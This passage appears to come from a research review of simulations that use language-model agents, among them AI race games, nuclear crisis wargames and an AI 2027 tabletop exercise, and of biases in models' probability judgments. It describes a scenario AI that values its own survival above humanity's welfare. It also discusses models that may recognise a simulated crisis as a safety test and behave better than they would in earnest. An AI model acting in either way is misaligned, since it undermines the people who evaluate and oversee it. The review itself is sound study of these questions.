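A referee then worked out the consequences, a job that Rivera and colleagues divided between preset rules and a separate language model, GPT-3.5. The rules fixed how much each action changed the numbers describing the countries, and GPT-3.5 summarized how the world had changed. All eight agents learned of the day's events at the same time, and the next day began.

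The researchers ran the two-week simulation with five models and three opening situations: an invasion, a cyberattack and a calm start. All five models showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even from the calm start. The agents tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Language models vary from run to run, so we can learn little from simulating a fortnight only once. Many runs show which events are common, which happen occasionally, and what tends to come just before the occasional ones. The rates at which events occur in the simulation apply only to these agents under these rules, and extra runs don't bring them closer to the rates for real governments.

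The designers set by hand who takes part, what the players want, which actions are available, how each action changes the simulation's variables, which actions count as escalation, and when the game stops. If an invasion adds more to a country's resources than a trade deal does, an agent that pays attention to its resources has a reason to invade. No one can look up the correct values for these effects in a fictional country, and the values for real countries are not much easier to find.

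### The AI race as a game

A very small game has fewer parts set by hand, and a reader can check all of them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reduces the AI race to two companies and one repeated choice.

In each round, the two companies simultaneously choose Safe development, which moves a company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. They split 4 units of income in proportion to the steps they take that round, and a company that plays Safe pays 1 unit for safety work. If both play Safe, each nets 4/2 − 1 = 1. If only one plays Unsafe, it nets 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 and its rival nets 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6. If both play Unsafe, each nets 4/2 = 2.

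The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, there is a 20% chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 units, or the two companies split the prize if they tie. The winner, or each company after a tie, then risks a setback that wipes out all its earnings. A company that loses the race does not face this risk. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

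Suppose the maximum setback risk is 60% and both companies have played Safe for four rounds, so each has 4 steps and 4 units. In round five, company A plays Unsafe and company B plays Safe. A now has 5.5 steps and 6.4 units, and B has 5 steps and 4.6 units. A has played Unsafe in one round out of five, so its setback risk is 1/5 × 60% = 12%.

If the race ends there, A can expect 0.88 × 106.4 = 93.6 units, and B keeps 4.6. If A had also played Safe, they would have tied with 55 each. If both had played Unsafe, they would have tied with an expected 0.88 × 56 = 49.3 each. So in a round that turns out to be the last, Unsafe gives a company a higher expected total whatever its rival does, but two companies that both play Unsafe end up with less than two that both play Safe.

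The risk builds up over a whole race, and the maximum matters much more. The table gives a company's expected earnings over an average race if each side makes the same choice in every round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

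At 10% there is hardly a dilemma, since two companies that race earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60% a company should be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful, and race if it doesn't. The same is true at 90%, but racing against a rival that races gains almost nothing.

### How people played it

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Every 100 units were worth £2. The researchers had said in advance that they would test whether people play Safe more often when the maximum risk is 90% than when it is 60%. They found no difference, with people choosing Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% of the time at 60% from the second round on. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either.

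The researchers later added the 10% version, in which Unsafe choices rose to 64.0%. One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference, but the group averages are clear. The gap from the other two groups was about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. People's behaviour changed surprisingly little, given how much the payoffs change between 10% and 60%.

The paper's main claims come from analyses that the researchers did not plan in advance. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had played Unsafe as after a rival had played Safe. This could be because companies match each other's recklessness, or because some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. The type of regression the researchers had preregistered accounts for such differences by giving each pair its own baseline. In a regression of this type,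 the coefficient for the rival's last move was 0.28, compared with 0.64 in the most similar model without pair baselines. The lower coefficient narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first-round choice, the p-value rises to 0.11. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, the combined coefficients imply that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. The experiment doesn't establish that fear of falling behind drives unsafe development, though it is a plausible motive.

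The game also leaves out the main reason people worry about AI races, which is that they could harm people outside the race. A setback in the game hurts only the company that took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would weigh a prize against a danger to everyone else.

### How language models played it

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared the human players with seven language models, each playing against itself. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this paper. It calls the models frontier models, but most are small, cheap versions. The table shows how often each played Unsafe in the first five rounds.

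| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

The averages can be misleading because they combine different risk levels. Opus 5 played Unsafe 33% of the time overall, but it did so on nearly every turn when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The overall rate implies that it mostly played Safe at 60% too. This pattern matches the highest-earning choice in every column of the earnings table for a company facing a copy of itself. Whether or not Opus 5 calculated the payoffs, its choices followed them far more closely than people's did.

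People differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues used software to group the histories of the first five rounds by similarity, without specifying the patterns in advance, and found eleven common patterns. Humans showed all eleven, while all of Opus 5's histories fell into two of them and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

This matters because a few unusual companies can make a race unsafe. Suppose 10% of companies always play Unsafe, and the rest start Safe and then copy their rival's last move. With random pairing, 19% of races will include at least one company that always plays Unsafe, and both companies in those races will play Unsafe from the second round on. If the same agent simulates every company, and it starts Safe and then copies its rival, no race will ever turn unsafe. Even a thousand runs wouldn't reveal the danger, because none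 would include a company that always plays Unsafe.

A designer might try to restore the variety by giving the agents different personalities. Pham and colleagues wrote six levels of risk appetite into the prompts, and going from the lowest to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured risk appetite had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). So the personas create variety, but the designer largely decides how often the agents race.

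Adding rivals had no consistent effect. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). When the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it played Unsafe less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%). This is probably because playing Unsafe puts a company in the lead, so the leaders in those races were mostly companies that had already been taking risks. The human data could be confounded in the same way.

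A model may also make legal moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and correctly calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Opus 5 would probably do far better, but anyone running a more complicated simulation should still test its agents this way first, because an error in one round affects every later round.

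Doing the arithmetic for the players can also change the result. In one comparison, unsafe play was 52% without a card showing what each choice would mean for that round's payoff, progress and risk, and 61% with it, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The card only included information that already followed from the rules.

### Can a model stand in for a general?

Military planners have more experience with simulated decisions than AI researchers do, and they can compare the models with expert players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams playing the same game.

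The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. In the first move, the teams advised the president on how to respond to a standoff at sea and when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The second move took place after the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, whatever the team had recommended. Every team therefore faced nearly the same situations, which makes the teams easy to compare but removes most of the feedback that makes an agent simulation useful.

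The models' choices looked fairly human compared with random choices, but less so when each action was considered separately. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9.

The models simulated discussions less well than decisions. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to argue their way to an agreement. Longer discussions made the models' choices more aggressive. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to any of the models. Two years later, a persona could change some models' play in the race game almost from one extreme to the other. The games are too different for a clean comparison, but the models didn't respond to an assigned character as a person with that character would in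 either game.

In the most detailed recent crisis game, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers ranking how extreme they were.

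Each model played 14 times, counting a game against itself as two. The table shows how often it reached or exceeded each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These rates depend heavily on the rules. Payne's simulation included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen something drastic but less than total. Without the accident rule, its rate would have been 0%. Gemini's 7% comes from a single deliberate choice in 14 appearances, so even for this particular game, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 34%.

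Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With one, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as the threatened collapse of a regime, and Payne acknowledges that their effect can't be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario. Running each scenario with and without its deadline would separate the two effects.

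In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The set-up may also have contributed, because the game had winners and losers and Payne wrote one of the two leaders as tolerant of risk.

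Payne also finds support in the games for classic theories of nuclear strategy, such as Herman Kahn's idea of escalation as a ladder with many rungs. This is weak evidence, because the list of options was adapted from Kahn's ladder and the models had very probably read Kahn. The tournament also had no human players, so we can't tell from it whether experts given the same options, accidents and deadlines would have been more restrained.

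### An afternoon with people and dice

People play through AI crises as well. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of AI forecasters, describes AI systems that speed up AI research until they surpass humans by the end of 2027. It has two endings, but players can reach others when the forecasters' team runs it as a tabletop exercise. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes taking part in the exercise.

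About a dozen people played the game around a conference table, guided by a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team. One played the US president, another the chief of staff, and another the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace given in the scenario, whatever the players did. Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI itself. He rolled dice to determine its values, which produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

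The exercise has the same parts as Rivera's simulation, but the referee is a facilitator instead of software. Rolling dice for the AI's values is a good way to handle the fact that nobody knows what they would be. It makes the values an explicit assumption that changes between sessions, whereas a language model in the same role would bring whatever values it got from training. The pace of AI progress is fixed, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether that pace is likely.

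People bring experience from jobs in AI and national security, and unlike an agent with a menu of 27 actions, they can try something the designers didn't think of, which a facilitator can judge on the spot. But a session takes a dozen people an afternoon and produces only one path, so repeating it 100 times with comparable players is hardly possible.

Adler points out that his own plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. Giving his role to a language model would help only a little, since today's models aren't superintelligent either. A mixed game, with people playing the officials and a model playing the AI, might be more useful. The players would then have to respond to how a model actually behaves instead of how a person imagines it would, and the organisers could rerun the AI's decisions afterwards to see which were due to chance.

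### When the players know it is an exercise

All these results assume that an agent acts in a simulation roughly as it would in a real situation, and there are good reasons to doubt this. A model may treat a nuclear crisis as a board game, in which using every weapon is good play, or it may take the crisis for a safety test and behave better than it otherwise would. The first error would overstate how dangerous the model is and the second would understate it, but readers can't tell from the final score which occurred.

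Designers have differed on whether to tell agents that they are in a simulation. Rivera and colleagues didn't tell theirs, and said that the agents' actions would have real-world consequences. But their world of eight countries named after colours was obviously fictional, and a capable model might well have noticed. Lamparth and colleagues openly told their models to simulate a wargame. When they also emphasised that the players were only role-playing as military decision-makers, the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't measurably change.

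That result offers limited reassurance, because both versions of the prompt described a game, one more obviously than the other. The researchers didn't test what the models would do if they took the crisis to be real. The models were also much weaker than current ones, and a model that is better at reading a situation should be better at recognizing a staged one.

In the race game, the word "Unsafe" hints at what the researchers are looking for. Pham and colleagues replaced the two labels with the letters P and Q and told the same game as several stories. The model's choices differed between stories when P stood for Safe, in one case by 34 percentage points, but not when Q did. The model had failed a test of whether it understood the version where Q stood for Safe, so the result is weak evidence about recognition. It does show that the rate of unsafe play can depend on which letter the designer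 picks for each choice.

A better experiment would run the same crisis in three versions, telling the model that it is an exercise, that it is real, or neither. At the end of each run, the researchers would ask the model which it had believed. If the model behaved the same way in all three versions, and also in the runs where it said it had believed the crisis was real, there would be less reason to worry that recognising a simulation changes its behaviour. The model could still hide its suspicions or be wrong about what they were.

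Experiments with people have a similar problem. The online players in the race experiment had a few pounds at stake, and no expert in Lamparth's wargame believed that ships were in danger. But researchers can compare how people behave in wargames with the long record of how leaders have behaved in real crises, and no such record exists for language models in command.

### Finding paths and testing rules

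A simulation can be useful even if it is wrong about how often each outcome occurs, because a course of events only has to be possible to be worth knowing about. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, often doing less than it had announced, then chose a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline. Gemini, its opponent, had noted the empty threats and forecast that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. A government or an AI company could make the same mistake about a rival that has always been cautious but is about to run out of time. Planners don't need to know how often such reversals happen to check whether their own assessments rely on a rival's past restraint.

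Agents are also good at producing many possibilities. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) used simulated participants to trace the consequences of four uses of AI, including a chatbot that impersonates a dead relative. The participants began with the direct consequences, then considered the consequences of those, and finally the effects on society as a whole. For each use, 30 runs produced between 86 and 110 consequences, which the researchers reduced to between 27 and 47 distinct risks.

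Human experts who did the same exercise found fewer risks. Their risks were typically less far-reaching, but other experts judged them more likely. Fröhling and colleagues therefore suggest using agents to broaden the list of risks and people to judge them. However, a long list takes time to read, and a vivid but improbable chain of events can distract readers from a dull but likely one.

Researchers can also use simulations to compare rules, as the race game illustrates. In the version with a 60% maximum risk, a company that expects its rival to race will race too. If a regulator fines companies 2 units for every Unsafe round, Safe earns more within each round, but the 100-unit prize still matters more. With the fine, a company whose rival always plays Unsafe can expect 20 units if it also races and 5.4 if it doesn't, so it still races.

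Now suppose that instead of the fine, the companies have to share the prize equally, whoever wins. Against the same rival, a company can expect 27.2 units if it races and 55.4 if it plays Safe. Against a Safe rival, it can expect 28.6 if it races and 59 if it plays Safe. Playing Safe is now the better strategy in both cases.

This arithmetic covers only companies that never change strategy. Agents could play thousands of races under each rule to test whether the result holds when companies copy each other, start aggressively or miscalculate. They might also find a loophole, such as staying Safe until the fifth round and racing from then on. Testing hundreds of rules with human players would be too slow and expensive, but the researchers could then test the two or three most promising ones that way. Earlier experiments with this game have already shown that people don't all play it alike.

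## Which human biases appear in model judgments

Language models and people behaved quite differently in the AI race game, so we can't assume that models share people's errors of judgement. Researchers have tested models for most of the errors that psychologists found in people, usually with short invented cases called vignettes. A vignette typically comes in two versions that should get the same answer, and a difference between the answers is a sign of bias. This method isolates a bias well but can't show how much the bias harms real forecasts. Only a few studies have examined that harm.

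### Errors that models largely avoid

Earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's answers. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight older models on nine biases, including anchoring and framing. Putting a neutral message before the vignette increased the measured bias in seven of the eight models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.35 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale counts shifts in either direction, so it partly measures inconsistency, which is also a good reason to ask unrelated questions in separate sessions.

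Current models also handle base rates well when the numbers are stated explicitly. Suppose 1% of AI systems are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 systems, the test flags 90 dangerous ones and 990 safe ones, so a flagged system has an 8.3% chance of being dangerous. People often ignore the 1% and conclude that a flagged system is probably dangerous.

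*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on problems with the same kind of numbers. Their direct answers were almost exactly right. When the numbers were scattered through a story, four models that answered without a reasoning stage were off by 11 to 26 percentage points on average. A fifth, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned first and made almost no errors.

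The conjunction error, rating a detailed story as more likely than one of its parts, is much rarer in models than in people. Imannezhad and colleagues found it in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's, in a 2026 experiment cited by Jhang. Cho and Koshiyama found no such errors in Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3 using *OptimismBench*, a set of invented test cases from July 2026. The rate was 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large.

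Seeing related statements together helps a model avoid the conjunction fallacy, which is rating a combined statement as more likely than one of its parts. One of Jhang's vignettes describes Tomasz, who hikes every weekend and lists the birds he sees. The model estimates the chance that he drives a long-haul truck, and the chance that he drives one and belongs to a birdwatching club. For such pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the combined statement 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to the single one, when they rated the two in separate sessions rather than together. This brought them closer to the fallacy but doesn't show that they usually committed it. A researcher who wants forecasts of both "a blackout" and "a blackout caused by an AI cyberattack" may therefore do better to ask for them together.

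### Anchoring on random numbers and on experts

Jhang tested anchoring with 50 factual questions. Before answering, the model was given a number either 50% above the true answer or a third below it, and was told that an unrelated random-number generator had produced it. The study's anchoring index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if estimates move in full proportion to it. For comparison, the median answers in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment give an index of about 0.31.

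GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 had low indices, and gpt-oss-120b's was 0.04. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.95, meaning its estimates after the high number were typically more than twice those after the low one.

The low anchoring scores are limited evidence that models resist anchoring, because a random number is unlikely to change an answer that a model can already get right. In a trial round, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests for them. A random number might have more influence on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, since nobody knows the true value.

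The original wheel-of-fortune question has a similar problem, since the experiment may be in the models' training data. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) therefore used it only as a check and ranked models on new questions. The study measured the probability that each of six small, old models assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, which can reveal a shift that a single answer would hide. Higher anchors mostly shifted probability towards higher answers.

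*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared models' forecasts of companies' earnings per share with and without access to the consensus of professional analysts. Showing models the consensus raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41% to 60%, but the forecasts were further from the earnings the companies later reported. The share of forecasts that beat the best individual analyst also fell by 7.4 percentage points.

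An expert consensus, unlike a random number, is real information, so a good forecaster should give it some weight. But the way these models weighted it made them less accurate. If a model has seen the experts' numbers, its agreement with them is therefore poor evidence that the experts are right.

### Framing and arithmetic

Jhang tested framing by describing the same facts in terms of success or failure. For example, if 60% of people are in group A, where 50% succeed, and 40% are in group B, where 40% succeed, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%. The other version gives the failure rates, 50% and 60%, but the question is still the chance of success, so the answer is again 46%.

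Across four models, the answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 points on average. Judging by the published errors, nearly all of this difference came from one model, Gemma 4 26B. When the prompt asked for the arithmetic step by step, the gap disappeared in all four models. Asking for the steps is a good remedy for this kind of problem, but the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 can't be calculated this way.

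Cho and Koshiyama found that estimates made after a single favourable sentence differed from those made after a single unfavourable one by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Sonnet 4.6. The sentences added facts, such as whether a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, so the differences don't measure the effect of framing alone. A good forecaster would also change her estimate, though perhaps by less.

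### Overconfidence takes two forms

A forecaster can be overconfident by stating probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, or by giving ranges that are too narrow. Evidence from real events conflicts on whether models' probabilities are overconfident. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. Most of the models did worse than a forecaster who used only the base rate.

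By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models were too cautious. The models were given news and market prices, but they mostly assigned lower probabilities than the market did to outcomes that came true. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were closest to the market. Bridgewater's team also found that models hedge, and corrected for this with a formula.

Looking only at outcomes that came true makes it hard to distinguish caution from ignorance. If the market gives an outcome 90% and a model gives it 60%, the model may be hedging or may have missed the reason for the market's higher estimate. To find out, researchers can take all the outcomes the model rated at 60%, including those that never happened, and count how many came true. If 80% did, the model was too cautious.

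Models resemble people much more when they estimate ranges. For example, the simulated Delphi panels often gave ranges for benchmark scores that were too narrow. A model can therefore give probabilities too close to 50% on yes-or-no questions and still be overconfident about quantities. Pushing its probabilities away from 50% does not fix its ranges.

### Saying yes, or saying no

People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. An early test for this in language models added phrases such as "don't you agree" to the questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, points out that a "yes" to such a question can mean either agreement or disagreement.

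Braun tested 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found that models lean towards answering "no" in English, the opposite of the human bias towards "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which summarises that result, found that some of the models it tested leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

These tests used questions with definite answers. To check for a similar bias in probability estimates, a model can be asked separately how likely an event is to happen and how likely it is not to happen. A biased model's two answers would add up to more or less than 100%. A model that leans towards yes would answer too high both times, giving a total above 100%. OptimismBench, despite its name, measures this total.

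### What OptimismBench measures

Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models from eight companies 60 invented situations, ten each about study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and work projects. In one, a student has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. One question asks for the probability that the student passes the exam, and a separate one asks for the probability of failure. The score for each situation is

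Skew = success − (100 − failure)

with both probabilities in percent, and a model's overall score is the average. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative ones. Asking in other languages made little difference. If the situation stated the probability, such as an admission rate of 25%, the models repeated it and the score was zero.

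The formula simplifies to success + failure − 100, so the score measures how far the total is above or below 100%. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the score unchanged, so it does not measure which outcome the model rated more likely.

For example, a model that gives success a 70% chance and failure a 50% chance scores +20, which counts as optimism. A model that gives success 50% and failure 70% gets the same score, even though it rates failure as more likely. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, which scores −8 and counts as pessimism. A 20% chance of passing and a 72% chance of failing would also score −8.

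The score also misses consistent optimism. If the student's true chance of passing is 50% and a model answers 80% for passing and 20% for failing, the model still scores zero.

We need to look at the two probabilities separately before calling a model optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama give the averages for six models, from a smaller set of runs, as distances from 50%. The table converts them back into probabilities.

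| Model | Average for success | Average for failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models gave failure a higher average probability than success. The other two, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini Flash 3, gave success the higher average, but by less than three points. Cho and Koshiyama describe GPT-5.4-mini's result as inflation of both probabilities rather than optimism.

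The claim that Sonnet 4.6 underestimates success and is nearly accurate about failure assumes that the correct probability is 50%, but invented situations have no correct probability. If such ventures really failed 56% of the time, Haiku 4.5 would be accurate about failure and overestimate success. If they failed half the time, it would be accurate about success and overestimate failure.

A smaller test applies the same formula to ratings of how significant a situation's opportunities and risks are. All seven models scored between +16 and +42, which Cho and Koshiyama take to mean that models give opportunities more weight. But the two ratings need not add up to 100, so a model that rates both the opportunities and the risks at 65 scores +30 even though it gives them equal weight.

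OptimismBench shows that models often assign inconsistent probabilities to an event and its opposite. It can't be used to estimate how large this error would be in a forecast of AI catastrophe, because its situations have plausible probabilities between 20% and 80%. An excess of ten points is modest in a forecast about a student's exam, but it is larger than AIRO's entire 6% forecast for 2050.

### Post-training moved the total both ways

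To find out where the inconsistency comes from, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models, trained only on a text corpus, with the chat models that developers post-trained from them. The table gives each model's Skew.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
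| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

The score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. The two models in each pair share an architecture and text corpus, so post-training is the likely cause. The evidence is weaker for some models, because about 40% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models and nearly 90% of those from the Mistral base model were unusable.

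A lower score isn't always better, since post-training brought Qwen3-14B's total almost exactly to 100% but pushed Qwen3-1.7B's further below 100%. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Llama's training rewards helpfulness while Qwen's gives more weight to truthfulness, but they haven't tested this explanation. Whether post-training also made any of these models more hopeful depends on how it changed the success and failure estimates separately.

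### When stronger evidence lowers the estimate

Cho and Koshiyama also checked whether estimates move in the right direction as evidence gets stronger. For example, a model might be told that a student has attended half the classes, then most of them, then all of them, and finally that the student also did well in a practice exam. If it answers 50%, 62%, 58% and 75%, its estimate has moved the wrong way on the second of three steps.

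In English, the five models' answers moved in the wrong direction 28% to 33% of the time. The highest rate in any language was 47%, for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese, close to the rate random answers would give. A drop of one point counts the same as a drop of twenty, so some of these reversals may be small random variations. Reversals are still far more common than conjunction errors, even in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

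This weakness may matter more for risk estimates than the excess in the totals. SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes estimated lower risk for an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which looks like the same mistake. AIRO's conditional forecasts also depend on models responding sensibly to a higher capability score. OptimismBench had no human participants, so we don't know whether people would do better on these tests.

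### Errors that come from the format

The layout of a question can change a model's answer even when the content stays the same. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested three models that are now old: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. On opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. In paired comparisons, 30% to 66% of their choices depended on which item came first. People are also sensitive to the order of options, but a researcher can ask a model the same question again in reverse order without it remembering the first attempt.

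The answer scale also affects models' accuracy. Jhang asked four models for probabilities on a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100. Their average error rose by about 7 percentage points when the figures in the question were percentages, and by 8 to 12 points when they were frequencies.

On the ordinary percentage scale, 31% of answers contained a number copied from the question. Using smaller scales almost eliminated copying, partly because many of the numbers no longer fitted, but it also made the answers less accurate.

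### Trying to correct a model with words

One possible remedy is to warn the model about its bias. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which by their measure removed about a third of its Skew. They tested the warning on only one model, and they warned it about optimism even though it gave failure a slightly higher average probability than success.

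The best test with real forecasts uses older models. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score, with negative numbers meaning improvement.

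| What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Reason in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 |
| Beware of round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt worsened them by slightly more than the gap between superforecasters and the public in ForecastBench's first results (0.025), although the questions were different. It also moved forecasts further from 50%, from an average distance of 13.4 points with the plain request to 19.9, without making them more accurate. The warning about overconfidence hardly changed that distance (13.7 points).

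Schoenegger and colleagues then tried combinations of prompts and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt reliably improved the forecasts. Newer models may respond differently, but developers can't assume that a sensible-sounding instruction will help.

Warnings also work better for some errors than for others. Huang and colleagues found that instructions greatly reduced the preference for the first option, but slightly lowered accuracy on judgment tasks such as anchoring. A model can easily follow an instruction to ignore the order of a list, but ignoring an anchor is harder because the model has no access to the answer it would have given without one.

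Another idea is to ask a model for several estimates at once, in the hope that their errors cancel. Jhang had models give five estimates with a weight for each, then took the weighted average. Only one of the planned comparisons with a single direct answer showed a difference clearly large enough to matter. In that comparison, gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then asked for the event's probability, which should be 100%, and its error grew by about ten points. On the same task, Sonnet 5.5's error fell by about four points.

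The effect on anchoring differed between models. Qwen3-8B's anchoring index fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. In a later experiment with four other set-ups, the average error on base-rate problems was 5.1 points when the model answered directly, 7.8 when it gave several estimates, and 10.5 when it also had to supply weights. Step-by-step arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8 points. Giving several estimates reduced the average framing error, but mainly by correcting Gemma 4's mistakes.

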